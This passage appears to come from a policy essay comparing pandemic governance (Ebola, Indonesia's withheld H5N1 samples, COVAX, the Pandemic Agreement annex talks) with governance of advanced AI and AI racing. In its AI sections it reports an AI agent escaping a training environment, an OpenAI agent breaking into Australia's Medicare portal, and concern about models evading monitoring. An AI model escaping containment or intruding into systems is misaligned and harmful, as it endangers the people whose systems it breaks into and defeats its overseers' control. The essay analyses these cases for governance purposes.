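The response was fast only if measured from September, since Médecins Sans Frontières had warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. President Obama announced the American deployment two days before the Council voted, so the resolution did not cause it. By the time the soldiers had built 11 treatment centers in Liberia, the number of cases had fallen sharply. The *New York Times* found that the centers treated 28 Ebola patients in total and that nine of the centers treated none. Spending the same money on more nurses and laboratories in the spring would probably have saved more lives than spending it on buildings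 in the winter.

### Whose diseases count

Other patients suffered while the world concentrated on Ebola. In *Malaria morbidity and mortality in Ebola-affected countries* (2015), Walker and colleagues modeled the effect of clinics closing, or patients being too afraid to visit them, in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and estimated that untreated malaria killed an extra 10,900 people in 2014. Ebola killed about 11,300 during the whole epidemic. Tuberculosis killed about 1.5 million people worldwide in 2014, but the Council has never passed a comparable resolution on tuberculosis or malaria.

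An American or European security official can rationally rank Ebola above malaria, since the official is protecting a particular state and malaria is unlikely to spread widely in Ohio or Bavaria. Irwin, in *Indonesia and Global Health Diplomacy*, asks "whose security for whom?" and warns that governments that treat health as a security issue may become protectionist. Irwin also notes that the security frame distorted research on AIDS by encouraging people to ask how the disease causes states to fail and to neglect its complex relationship with poverty.

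Travel bans are the plainest form of protectionism. In resolution 2177 the Council called on governments to lift general travel and border restrictions, which were isolating the affected countries. Canada and Australia co-sponsored the resolution, but within six weeks the same fear that had produced the airlift led them both to stop issuing visas to most people from those countries.

Closing a border early can work, as it did for New Zealand in 2020, but travel bans also punish countries for giving warning. On November 24, 2021, South Africa reported the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa within days, although the variant was already in the Netherlands. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions amounted to punishing the country for its advanced genetic sequencing. A country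 with worse laboratories would have reported later and might have avoided the ban.

### Indonesia withholds its bird flu samples

For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to the World Health Organization (WHO) without payment or any formal treaty. WHO's partner laboratories tracked how the viruses changed and passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers. H5N1 bird flu hit Indonesia hardest. The country reported 116 human cases between July 2005 and December 2007, 81 percent of them fatal, according to *Viral Sovereignty* (Hong, 2018).

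In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending influenza virus samples. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces the decision to an Australian company's development of a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO also acknowledged that patent applications had been filed on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that had supplied them. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the vaccines.

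There was also too little vaccine at any price. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (2007), an Indonesian official said that manufacturers could supply only 40 million people in a world of more than 6 billion. WHO estimated capacity at about 350 million doses of seasonal flu vaccine a year, which was far higher but would still have left most of the world without any.

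The US health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of wanting royalties. An adviser to Indonesia's health minister replied that the country wanted a way to make future pandemic vaccines accessible to developing countries, perhaps through bulk purchases or lower prices for poor countries, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

Each side had a legal argument. Indonesia invoked sovereignty and the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that lets a country demand consent and agreed terms before outsiders use its genetic resources. Fidler thinks the treaty fits this case poorly because governments wrote it to protect plants and animals that a country conserves and uses, whereas Indonesia had not cultivated the virus and everyone wanted to eradicate it.

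The United States relied on new International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007. They oblige governments to give WHO "public health information" about dangerous outbreaks, and Washington argued that this included samples. But the regulations list information such as laboratory results and numbers of deaths, and do not expressly require governments to share samples. Fidler concludes that the legal dispute may have mattered less than the fact that Indonesia had the viruses and others needed them.

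From a human security point of view, Indonesia was right that a warning system should protect the people whose infections supply the warning. But withholding the samples was dangerous, because without them scientists could not follow the virus properly or keep diagnostic tests up to date, and Indonesians were the people most at risk from that. Indonesian patients had no say in their government's decision or in the manufacturers' prices.

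The tactic forced other governments to negotiate. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries $18 million for vaccine production and a stockpile. In May WHO's members called for fair sharing of viruses and benefits. Indonesia sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali later that year, but in October 2009 its new health minister still refused to resume regular sharing until a global mechanism existed, according to the Taipei Times (2009).

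### Samples for vaccines

By then the world had an influenza pandemic, though of a different and milder strain, H1N1. Rich countries had signed contracts in advance for most of the vaccine. WHO eventually distributed about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, many of them after the worst was over. In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which works like this:

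1. A national laboratory sends a flu virus with pandemic potential to WHO's network. The laboratories in the network agree not to seek patents on the material.
2. A manufacturer that wants the virus signs a contract with WHO and chooses its commitments from a list. It might donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine, for example, and reserve another 10 percent at affordable prices.
3. Companies that use the network also pay WHO a yearly contribution, which goes to laboratories, surveillance and preparation for a pandemic.
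4. If a pandemic comes, WHO receives its share as the vaccine leaves the factory and distributes it according to need.

The timing in the last step is essential. If a company makes 50 million doses a month and has promised 10 percent, WHO gets 5 million in the first month. Under an ordinary donation, WHO might get nothing until the company had filled rich countries' orders. The contract also commits the company before the emergency, when the promise is easier to make because governments aren't yet demanding the doses.

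In the interview *One world, one health*, the virologist Peiris says the framework "hasn't totally solved the problem" but is a start. A colleague, Horby, credits Indonesia's refusal with forcing people to think about fair sharing. The framework's main weakness is that it covers only influenza. No influenza pandemic has tested it, so nobody knows whether governments would let a factory on their territory honor its contract while their own citizens were waiting.

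### COVID-19

COVID-19 came from a coronavirus, for which no such contracts existed. In 2020, WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research fund CEPI set up COVAX to buy vaccines for the whole world. Its target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for the most vulnerable 20 percent of people in each participating country.

Rich governments joined COVAX but also bought directly from manufacturers. In December 2020 the People's Vaccine Alliance, a group of charities, calculated that countries with 14 percent of the world's population had bought 53 percent of the most promising vaccines. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate every Canadian five times. Some of this buying was insurance, since nobody had known which vaccines would work, but when several worked, those governments kept their priority access. In January 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that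 at least 49 richer countries had given 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had given just 25 doses.

India was supposed to supply much of COVAX's vaccine, but it restricted exports in spring 2021 as infections surged at home. By the end of that year, COVAX had delivered just over 900 million doses, less than half its target. It came close to 2 billion only by the time it closed at the end of 2023, when many countries no longer needed the doses urgently.

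Watson and colleagues, in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), estimated that about 157,000 more people would have survived if every country had reached COVAX's 20 percent vaccination target in 2021, and about 600,000 more if every country had reached WHO's 40 percent target. Moore and colleagues, in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (2022), estimated that sharing doses fairly from the start would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

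These results come from models that assume poor countries could have given the injections and people would have accepted them. Even so, vaccinating healthy 30-year-olds in Canada before nurses in Malawi is hard to defend unless a government's duty to its own citizens overrides nearly everything else, as many voters believe it does.

The national security frame also had a great success. Operation Warp Speed, run jointly by the US health and defense departments, put more than $10 billion into developing and making vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Watson and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, many times the number lost to unequal access. A fair system that produced the vaccines a year later would have been much worse for poor countries too. But Warp Speed didn't require governments to hoard the vaccines. They could have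 made the same investment and guaranteed other countries a share through advance contracts like those for influenza.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members tried to write such a guarantee into the legally binding Pandemic Agreement, which WHO says the World Health Assembly adopted on May 20, 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favor, none voted against and 11 abstained. Article 12 extends the influenza bargain to other dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they made them, and would donate at least half of that share.

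The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which they still haven't finished. According to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, the agreement will open for signature only after they adopt the annex, so no country has been able to ratify it. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The annex was due in May 2026, but the Assembly extended the talks by a year. The ninth round ended on November 13, 2026 without agreement, though one of the chairs reported considerable progress. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March. Governments aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

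Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals.

| | Africa Group's "federated" model | European Union's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and raw data | The countries or regions that provide them | Existing laboratories and databases, under shared rules |
| Main aim | Control by the providers, and binding duties for users early on | Flexibility, and the broadest possible participation |
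| Obvious danger | Researchers may avoid the system | Companies may get the data and owe nothing |

More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025 that would tie access to benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialized countries object that contracts covering even the earliest research would slow scientists and burden small companies. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that the EU's negotiator has criticized a "transactional approach." Indonesia, which now speaks for an alliance of developing countries, replied that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to.

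The negotiators also disagree about how early the bargain should begin. Many countries, especially developed ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others reply that scientists may find such a virus in remote wildlife where it threatens nobody yet. In Ramakrishnan (2026), *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a delegate from a developing country rejects any duty to share samples while rich countries refuse contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. That position is reasonable, because an outbreak that never becomes a pandemic can still devastate the country where it starts.

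On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and American diplomats stopped taking part in the negotiations. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026), the US also blocked a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness in the fall of 2026, and the director of its disease control agency cited "divisive ideologies." The General Assembly adopted the declaration anyway (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

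The United States is making its own agreements instead, committing about $14 billion to health deals with 35 countries. *A Closer Look* (Patnaik, 2026) publishes the terms on sharing specimens and biological data from the agreements with Nigeria and Zambia. Ghana's president, John Mahama, said his cabinet had rejected an agreement that required sharing pathogen information as well as medical records, and called the terms "humiliating." *Despite The Deadline, US Bilateral Health Deals Not Ready For Implementation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Zimbabwe and Namibia have also refused, mainly because of demands for health data. An analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen, summarized in *By 2030, US To Cut Health Funding To 18 Countries By 59%* (Cullinan, 2026), finds that the new agreements come with much less American money than before 2025.

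Separate agreements make some sense for an American official concerned only with national security, because the United States can get samples without promising vaccines to the whole world. But a new virus is as likely to appear in a country that refused to sign as in one that signed, and Ghana now has less reason to warn Washington quickly.

### Incident reports and penalties in AI

An early report about a dangerous AI system helps others in much the same way a virus sample does. If an AI agent breaks out of one company's test environment, other companies can look for the same weakness in theirs, and hospitals and government agencies can check their networks. The company that reports gets little of this benefit but suffers most of the harm from reporting, as South Africa did.

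The incentive can be written as a simple condition. Let R be what a company loses by reporting an incident, H what it loses if others discover that it concealed one, and p the chance of discovery. A company that considers only its own interests reports if

$$R < p \times H$$

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost contracts and lawsuits. If 10 percent of concealed incidents come to light, the company will report only if being caught would cost it more than $500 million. If half come to light, that threshold falls to $100 million. Governments can therefore encourage reporting by raising the penalty for concealment, inspecting more often or making reporting less costly.

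Health officials have had some success with the last of these. The influenza database GISAID encouraged scientists to share genetic data by requiring users to register, acknowledge contributors and try to collaborate with them, according to *Data, disease and diplomacy*. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. An AI regulator could likewise waive fines for companies that report within a day or two. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

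But unlike South Africa, which didn't create Omicron, an AI company that reports an incident has usually built the system that caused it. Full immunity would leave the victims without compensation. A fairer rule would keep the company liable for the harm, add no penalty if it disclosed the incident promptly, and add a heavy one if it concealed it. Employees need protection too, because an engineer who fears dismissal will be slow to report a dangerous model. In Wuhan, the police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about a new disease days before the world knew of it.

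### Access as the price of restraint

AI diplomats could also borrow from nuclear diplomacy the idea of offering benefits in return for restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that give up nuclear weapons are entitled to share in peaceful nuclear technology. A country without a leading AI company might similarly agree not to host unlicensed data centers and to ban open-weight models that can help design a virus. In return, it would get cheap computing power, access to strong models and early fixes for software flaws. Fixes would be the easiest benefit to share, because a clinic in Eritrea can install one without depriving a hospital in Ohio, and a fixed server is harder for criminals to use against anyone. A new UN dialogue on AI gives governments a place to discuss such terms.

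Most countries have less to bargain with than Indonesia had. Vaccine scientists needed Indonesian viruses and couldn't get them elsewhere. If Ghana refused to join an AI agreement, the companies in California would hardly notice. Some countries have minerals, cheap electricity or many potential customers, and could act together. But Cullinan reports that Guinea signed a minerals agreement with the United States around the same time as its health agreement. A poor country that trades its resources for help one deal at a time may get bad terms.

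The comparison with AI is also limited because a flu virus is not a strategic asset. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, and an army that released an influenza virus would soon infect its own soldiers. Indonesia withheld its samples to get vaccines, not for military use. Advanced AI, by contrast, can help an army choose targets and an intelligence service break into networks, so a government that shares it may be strengthening a rival.

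An AI model is more like a vaccine in early 2021 than like a virus, in that it is valuable and most of its makers are in a few countries. Governments hoarded vaccines even though vaccines have no military use and sending 10 million doses to Ghana would not have made Ghana a danger to anyone. They will probably be less willing to share a technology that their armies want.

AI is easier to share than vaccines in one way, because a company can let people abroad use a model over the internet without handing over the weights, and the main scarce resource is computing power. But the company or its government can cut off that access at any time. A country that had accepted restraint in exchange for access would then lose what it was promised, so it would need the kind of binding contract that developing countries are demanding for vaccines.

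Incident reports are a more promising place to start, because a useful warning can describe how a system failed without revealing how to build it. Governments will still withhold reports that expose secret capabilities. But rivals have cooperated on shared dangers before. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine to a WHO campaign led by an American doctor. The campaign eradicated the disease while the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles.

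## Whether a national security frame drives an AI race

The smallpox campaign shows that rivals can cooperate against one danger while they race over another. Critics of the national security frame think that how officials describe a danger helps determine whether rivals race over it. They argue that if officials keep describing AI as a contest with China, it will become one. Defenders reply that the contest exists anyway and officials are only describing it.

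Governments or companies are racing if they move faster, or skip precautions, because they expect a rival to get ahead. Heavy spending alone is not a race. Critics claim that describing AI as a national security issue causes some of this behavior. The opposing claim, which leads to different predictions, is that rivalry produces both the behavior and the description.

| What to look at | If the frame drives the race | If rivalry drives the frame |
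|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials change their language, then speed up | Rivals speed up, then officials change their language |
| The same rivals and several technologies | They race over whatever they call national security | They race over whatever is most useful in war |
| A change of language while the rivalry stays the same | Precautions change too | Precautions stay as they were |

Both claims may be partly true. A government that fears a rival may start to describe AI as a weapon. The rival hears this and speeds up its AI development, which gives the first government more reason to fear it.

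### Sears's three cases

Nathan Sears, who proposed existential security in 2020, made the most developed case against the national security frame in his 2023 dissertation. He asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to all of humanity. In his theory, the great powers decide the outcome because no world government can act for humanity. Their leaders face two competing accounts of the danger, one in which the technology threatens everybody and the powers should restrain one another, and another in which a rival threatens the nation, which must therefore stay ahead. Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with standing warns of a threat to humanity and states don't do enough to reduce it.

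He studied three cases in detail:

- **Control of atomic energy, 1942–1946.** The United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries built large arsenals.
- **The Biological Weapons Convention, 1968–1972.** The great powers agreed to ban an entire class of weapons.
- **Artificial intelligence, since 2014.** Scientists warned of a danger to humanity, but the great powers agreed on no serious restraint.

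His theory explains the outcomes with three variables: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the power and interests of the domestic groups that try to persuade the government, and leaders' beliefs about the threats. When these favor a national security frame, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. In 1946 the distribution of power was very unstable, because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was working hard to get it. By 1970 both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, and biological weapons would not have changed the balance much.

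Sears's theory is a weaker case against the national security frame than his readers sometimes suggest. The distribution of power and the interests of domestic groups exist before anyone chooses how to describe a technology. If they determine which description prevails, then rivalry explains much of the outcome and affects policy through the frame. Three cases with one success also can't separate the effect of the frame from the military value of the weapon. The ozone hole, one of the other cases Sears examined more briefly, doesn't separate them either, because states acted but no army wanted the chemicals that caused it.

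Other researchers don't treat the frame as the main cause of the failure of 1946. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political maneuvering in Washington. According to one, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. American officials did describe the bomb as a danger to humanity, but this didn't solve the problem of fairness, because Stalin still saw the United States as a rival with a nuclear monopoly.

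*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* traces the trouble to the system of sovereign states. Any serious plan to save humanity from nuclear weapons or climate change threatens that system, so policymakers inside it tend to "eternalize" the danger, coming to see it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. The paper's evidence comes from the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992. The climate talks are a useful case because they ran into similar difficulties without an arms race.

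*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but puts more weight on uncertainty. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered all of humanity. According to the author's own summary, President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies and alliances depended on the weapons. Leaders also had little reason to act on a danger that was small in any one year. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, a president would face a risk of about 4 percent over a four-year term, but the risk over a century would be

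$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The summary suggests that AI may work the same way. It borrows an analogy from Yudkowsky and Soares, two writers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. In the analogy, companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company could keep climbing for the money without thinking about China.

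### Whether "Situational Awareness" fuels the race it predicts

Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essays soon after they appeared in 2024. Aschenbrenner presents an American race for superintelligence largely as a forecast. Futerman thinks the forecast helps cause the race, because the government project it describes would need enormous sums, which officials would provide only if convinced that national survival was at stake. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly to the danger from AI.

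The word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasizes, but not whether he changed anyone's behavior. The timing is evidence against Futerman. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Washington restricted chip sales in October 2022, well before the essays. Private investors and large technology companies have also paid for most of the growth in American AI, so the spending did not depend on persuading Congress that the nation's survival was at stake.

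Futerman's better argument is that a country with a lead would find it hard to use it for safety. To get far ahead, its government has to convince officials, soldiers and voters that falling behind would be fatal, and it then has to convince the same people that slowing down is fine. Security agencies are also poor at noticing when their country is ahead. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, which was in fact ahead. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left for reasons of conscience.

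The theory has a problem of definition. Futerman first wrote that national securitization was dangerous by definition, because it leads to macrosecuritization failure and "failure" means that states did too little about the danger. A reader objected that a definition can't prove a fact about the world. Futerman conceded that he had worded the claim badly, called the definition slippery, and granted that states might act effectively even though nobody had persuaded them to think of humanity. The definition can lead to circular reasoning, because a researcher who knows that the powers built weapons will be tempted to conclude that the national account must have won. To avoid this, researchers would have to record which account leaders believed before looking at what they did. The Biological Weapons Convention is a hard case for this method.

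### When national interest produced restraint

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking the Soviet Union to do the same first. His speech mentioned humanity, but his government's internal reasons were mostly about national security. Germ weapons were slow and unreliable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons were also cheap, so a ban would benefit a country that was ahead in expensive weapons, while American research on them mainly risked showing poorer countries how to make a weapon that could kill millions of Americans.

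Under Sears's theory, this can count as a success for humanity because the powers agreed on a ban, but it fits at least as well as a success for national security. If so, a national security frame does not always lead to a race, and how states calculate their interests within it matters more. The same two rivals were competing over nuclear missiles at the time, also in the name of national security. The difference lay in what the weapons were good for, as one would expect if rivalry drives the frame.

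The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, partly inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Soviet officials had doubted that the Americans had really stopped. Nixon's restraint was worthwhile because it protected the world from an American germ program, but it did nothing to end the rivalry on the Soviet side.

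Nuclear arms control worked better when the parties could check on each other. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and each let the other's inspectors watch. The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Officials on both sides negotiated these cuts to make their own countries safer.

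The superpowers were slow to restrain themselves, however. According to one work in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once they were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other countries out. By then they had been building bombs for two decades. Such agreements are also fragile. The United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range warheads expired in February 2026. If AI follows the same path, governments will begin to restrain themselves only after they have built dangerous systems, and one of those systems may escape control before they agree on limits.

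### Whether racing weakens the country that races

Two papers from 2025 accept that national security is a proper aim and argue that racing is a bad way to pursue it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead. As an example he cites Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Congress also considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters said that such laws would lose the race to China. It did not pass. Abiri argues that the sacrifice depends on three assumptions and that all of them are false:

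1. **A lead lasts.** The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.
2. **Rules slow companies down a lot.** Research on environmental rules finds only small effects on competitiveness, and Abiri credits emission standards with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.
3. **Speed without rules makes a country safer.** Abiri expects it to help hostile propagandists first, then people who want to make biological weapons, and finally to produce AI systems that nobody can control.

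If the gap in test scores shrank at a steady rate, it halved about every six months. But a gap in scores is a poor measure of a lead in time, which is what Aschenbrenner's argument depends on. Two students who both approach 100 percent on an exam will have similar scores even if one finished the course a year earlier. Similarly, a Chinese company could stay eight months behind forever while the difference in scores kept falling.

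The rapid spread of AI is also a problem for Abiri's own remedy. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and publish the weights, American rules on biological capabilities will only delay the danger. His argument is stronger for harms that begin at home. Running untested software in a hospital does nothing to help the United States compete with China, and an American company that loses control of an AI agent endangers Americans first.

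Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a narrower argument about armies and infrastructure in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They point out that American engineers worked out how to measure acceptable risk during the nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should never expose people to a risk of more than about 100 deaths per million a year. That would be 34,000 deaths a year in a country of 340 million, so the figure was an upper limit rather than a target. It was useful because elected officials and the public could see it and argue about it.

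Starr distinguished the chance that one event kills many people from the yearly chance that any one person dies. He thought that autocracies and armies gave too much weight to the first because they cared about preserving the regime, while democracies used both. His distinction, which he made as a nuclear industry insider, is close to the one between national and human security. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now decide for themselves, in private, how much risk is acceptable, and use the race with China and talk of existential danger to justify it. Armies then adopt general-purpose models that would fail an ordinary safety review, and enemies can exploit their weaknesses.

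Starr's limits are evidence that an arms race doesn't force engineers to stop measuring risk, but they applied to power stations, and the weapons program was less careful. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The race with the Soviet Union left much more room for caution under civilian regulators than under generals, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's worry about military AI more than their praise of the period.

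### What a lead can buy

The best reply to both papers is Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a long lead has time to stop for safety checks. Modeling work in Hatz's review partly supports this, finding that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. The history of the hydrogen bomb also supports it. The United States moved slowly on the bomb while it had a nuclear monopoly, but five months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead, against the advice of a committee of leading scientists.

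A lead in AI is worth less if a country gains it by skipping safety work. A government that saves six months this way and later spends six months on safety comes out ahead only if the later work is more productive. It might be, because researchers can learn more from a nearly dangerous system than from an early one. But the country must still have its lead by then. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project, rejected plans to leave AI safety until the last moment. Soviet spies had got through even the security at Los Alamos, and he expected the main ideas to leak again and rivals to stay close.

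A long lead would also give China the reasons for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Export controls and tight security can lengthen a lead without reducing safety at home, so they are easier to defend than weaker rules.

### Washington in the autumn of 2026

American policy in late 2026 gives some evidence on whether the language used to describe AI risk changes the precautions taken against it. In September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

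Trump created an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the head of the country's intelligence agencies leads it and that its job is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, but also the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and it is supposed to consult consumers and religious groups. A week earlier, Trump had announced a voluntary accord under which AI companies would in effect police themselves.

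All this fits what Sears and Abiri would expect of a government that treats AI as a contest. An intelligence chief is in charge, leadership in AI comes first, and guardrails are acceptable only if the country keeps its lead. Yet Trump's language about the danger changed considerably in two months, while the rivalry with China and the opposition to strong rules stayed the same. This is consistent with the language having little effect on policy. Two months is a short time, though, and an administration that dislikes regulation in general would probably have resisted AI rules even if China had no AI companies.

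*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* found that the United States, the European Union and China talk about AI threats in similar ways but have different policies. If similar language accompanies a strict law in the EU and a voluntary accord in the United States, that language alone cannot explain why US rules are weak. A national security frame seems to make racing easier to justify and probably adds to a rival's fear, but the evidence that it starts races is weak.

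### Limits the companies propose

AI companies have shown that commercial competition can drive a race without military involvement. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, summarized in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic and Google had similarly capable models at the time, so a developer can pause without a long lead. But OpenAI also wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which suggests that it doesn't expect to accept that disadvantage often.

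In the same November 30 post, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender "humanity's control over its own future", which is the language of existential security. They did not specify the first limit, who would check on the companies, or any penalty.

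OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the probability $p_i$ to the word or part of a word that actually came next at each of N places in a text, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

L is called the loss. A model that gives every correct word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives each a 1 in 5 chance has a perplexity of 5. An agreement could forbid companies from going below a set perplexity until they could reliably monitor models below it.

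Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but thought loss would make a poor limit by itself. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples, with scores on Anthropic's scale of overall ability.

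| OpenAI model | Loss | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic found evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks had contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

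This resembles the early stage of an arms control negotiation, when the parties argue about what to count. Both companies gave something up to have the argument. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the weakness of a limit that nobody can check, and a limit based on a measure that a company can quietly distort would be little better.

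An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American, would not bind any Chinese developer. Under a common ceiling, a country that is behind could catch up to the ceiling before it had to stop. This is an advantage over the Baruch Plan, which would have frozen the Soviet Union's bomb program while the United States still had bombs. Chinese officials might find a ceiling fairer than export controls, but Americans who want a two-year lead would object to letting China catch up.

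## Who has the standing to govern advanced AI

OpenAI and Anthropic are debating how far AI may surpass people, a question that affects everyone, though nobody elected either company. A person or organization has standing in a decision if others accept its right to take part. Standing rests on different grounds in each of the four frames, so who takes part in decisions also differs.

| Frame | Who takes part | On what ground | To whom they answer |
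|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Presidents and ministers, intelligence agencies, contractors with clearance to see secrets | Legal authority and access to secrets | The voters, legislature and courts of one country |
| Human security | Affected people, civil society, international bodies, states without AI industries | Exposure to the harm | Members, donors or governments, depending on the participant |
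| Existential security | Scientists, and governments able to stop a dangerous project | Knowledge of the danger, or power to prevent it | Nobody in particular |
| Ordinary regulation | Legislators, regulators, companies, and injured people who sue | The law | Voters and courts |

The national security rule is the clearer of the first two. A president who makes a bad decision about AI can lose an election, but only citizens can vote in it, so the families in Minab have no say over the officials who chose the target.

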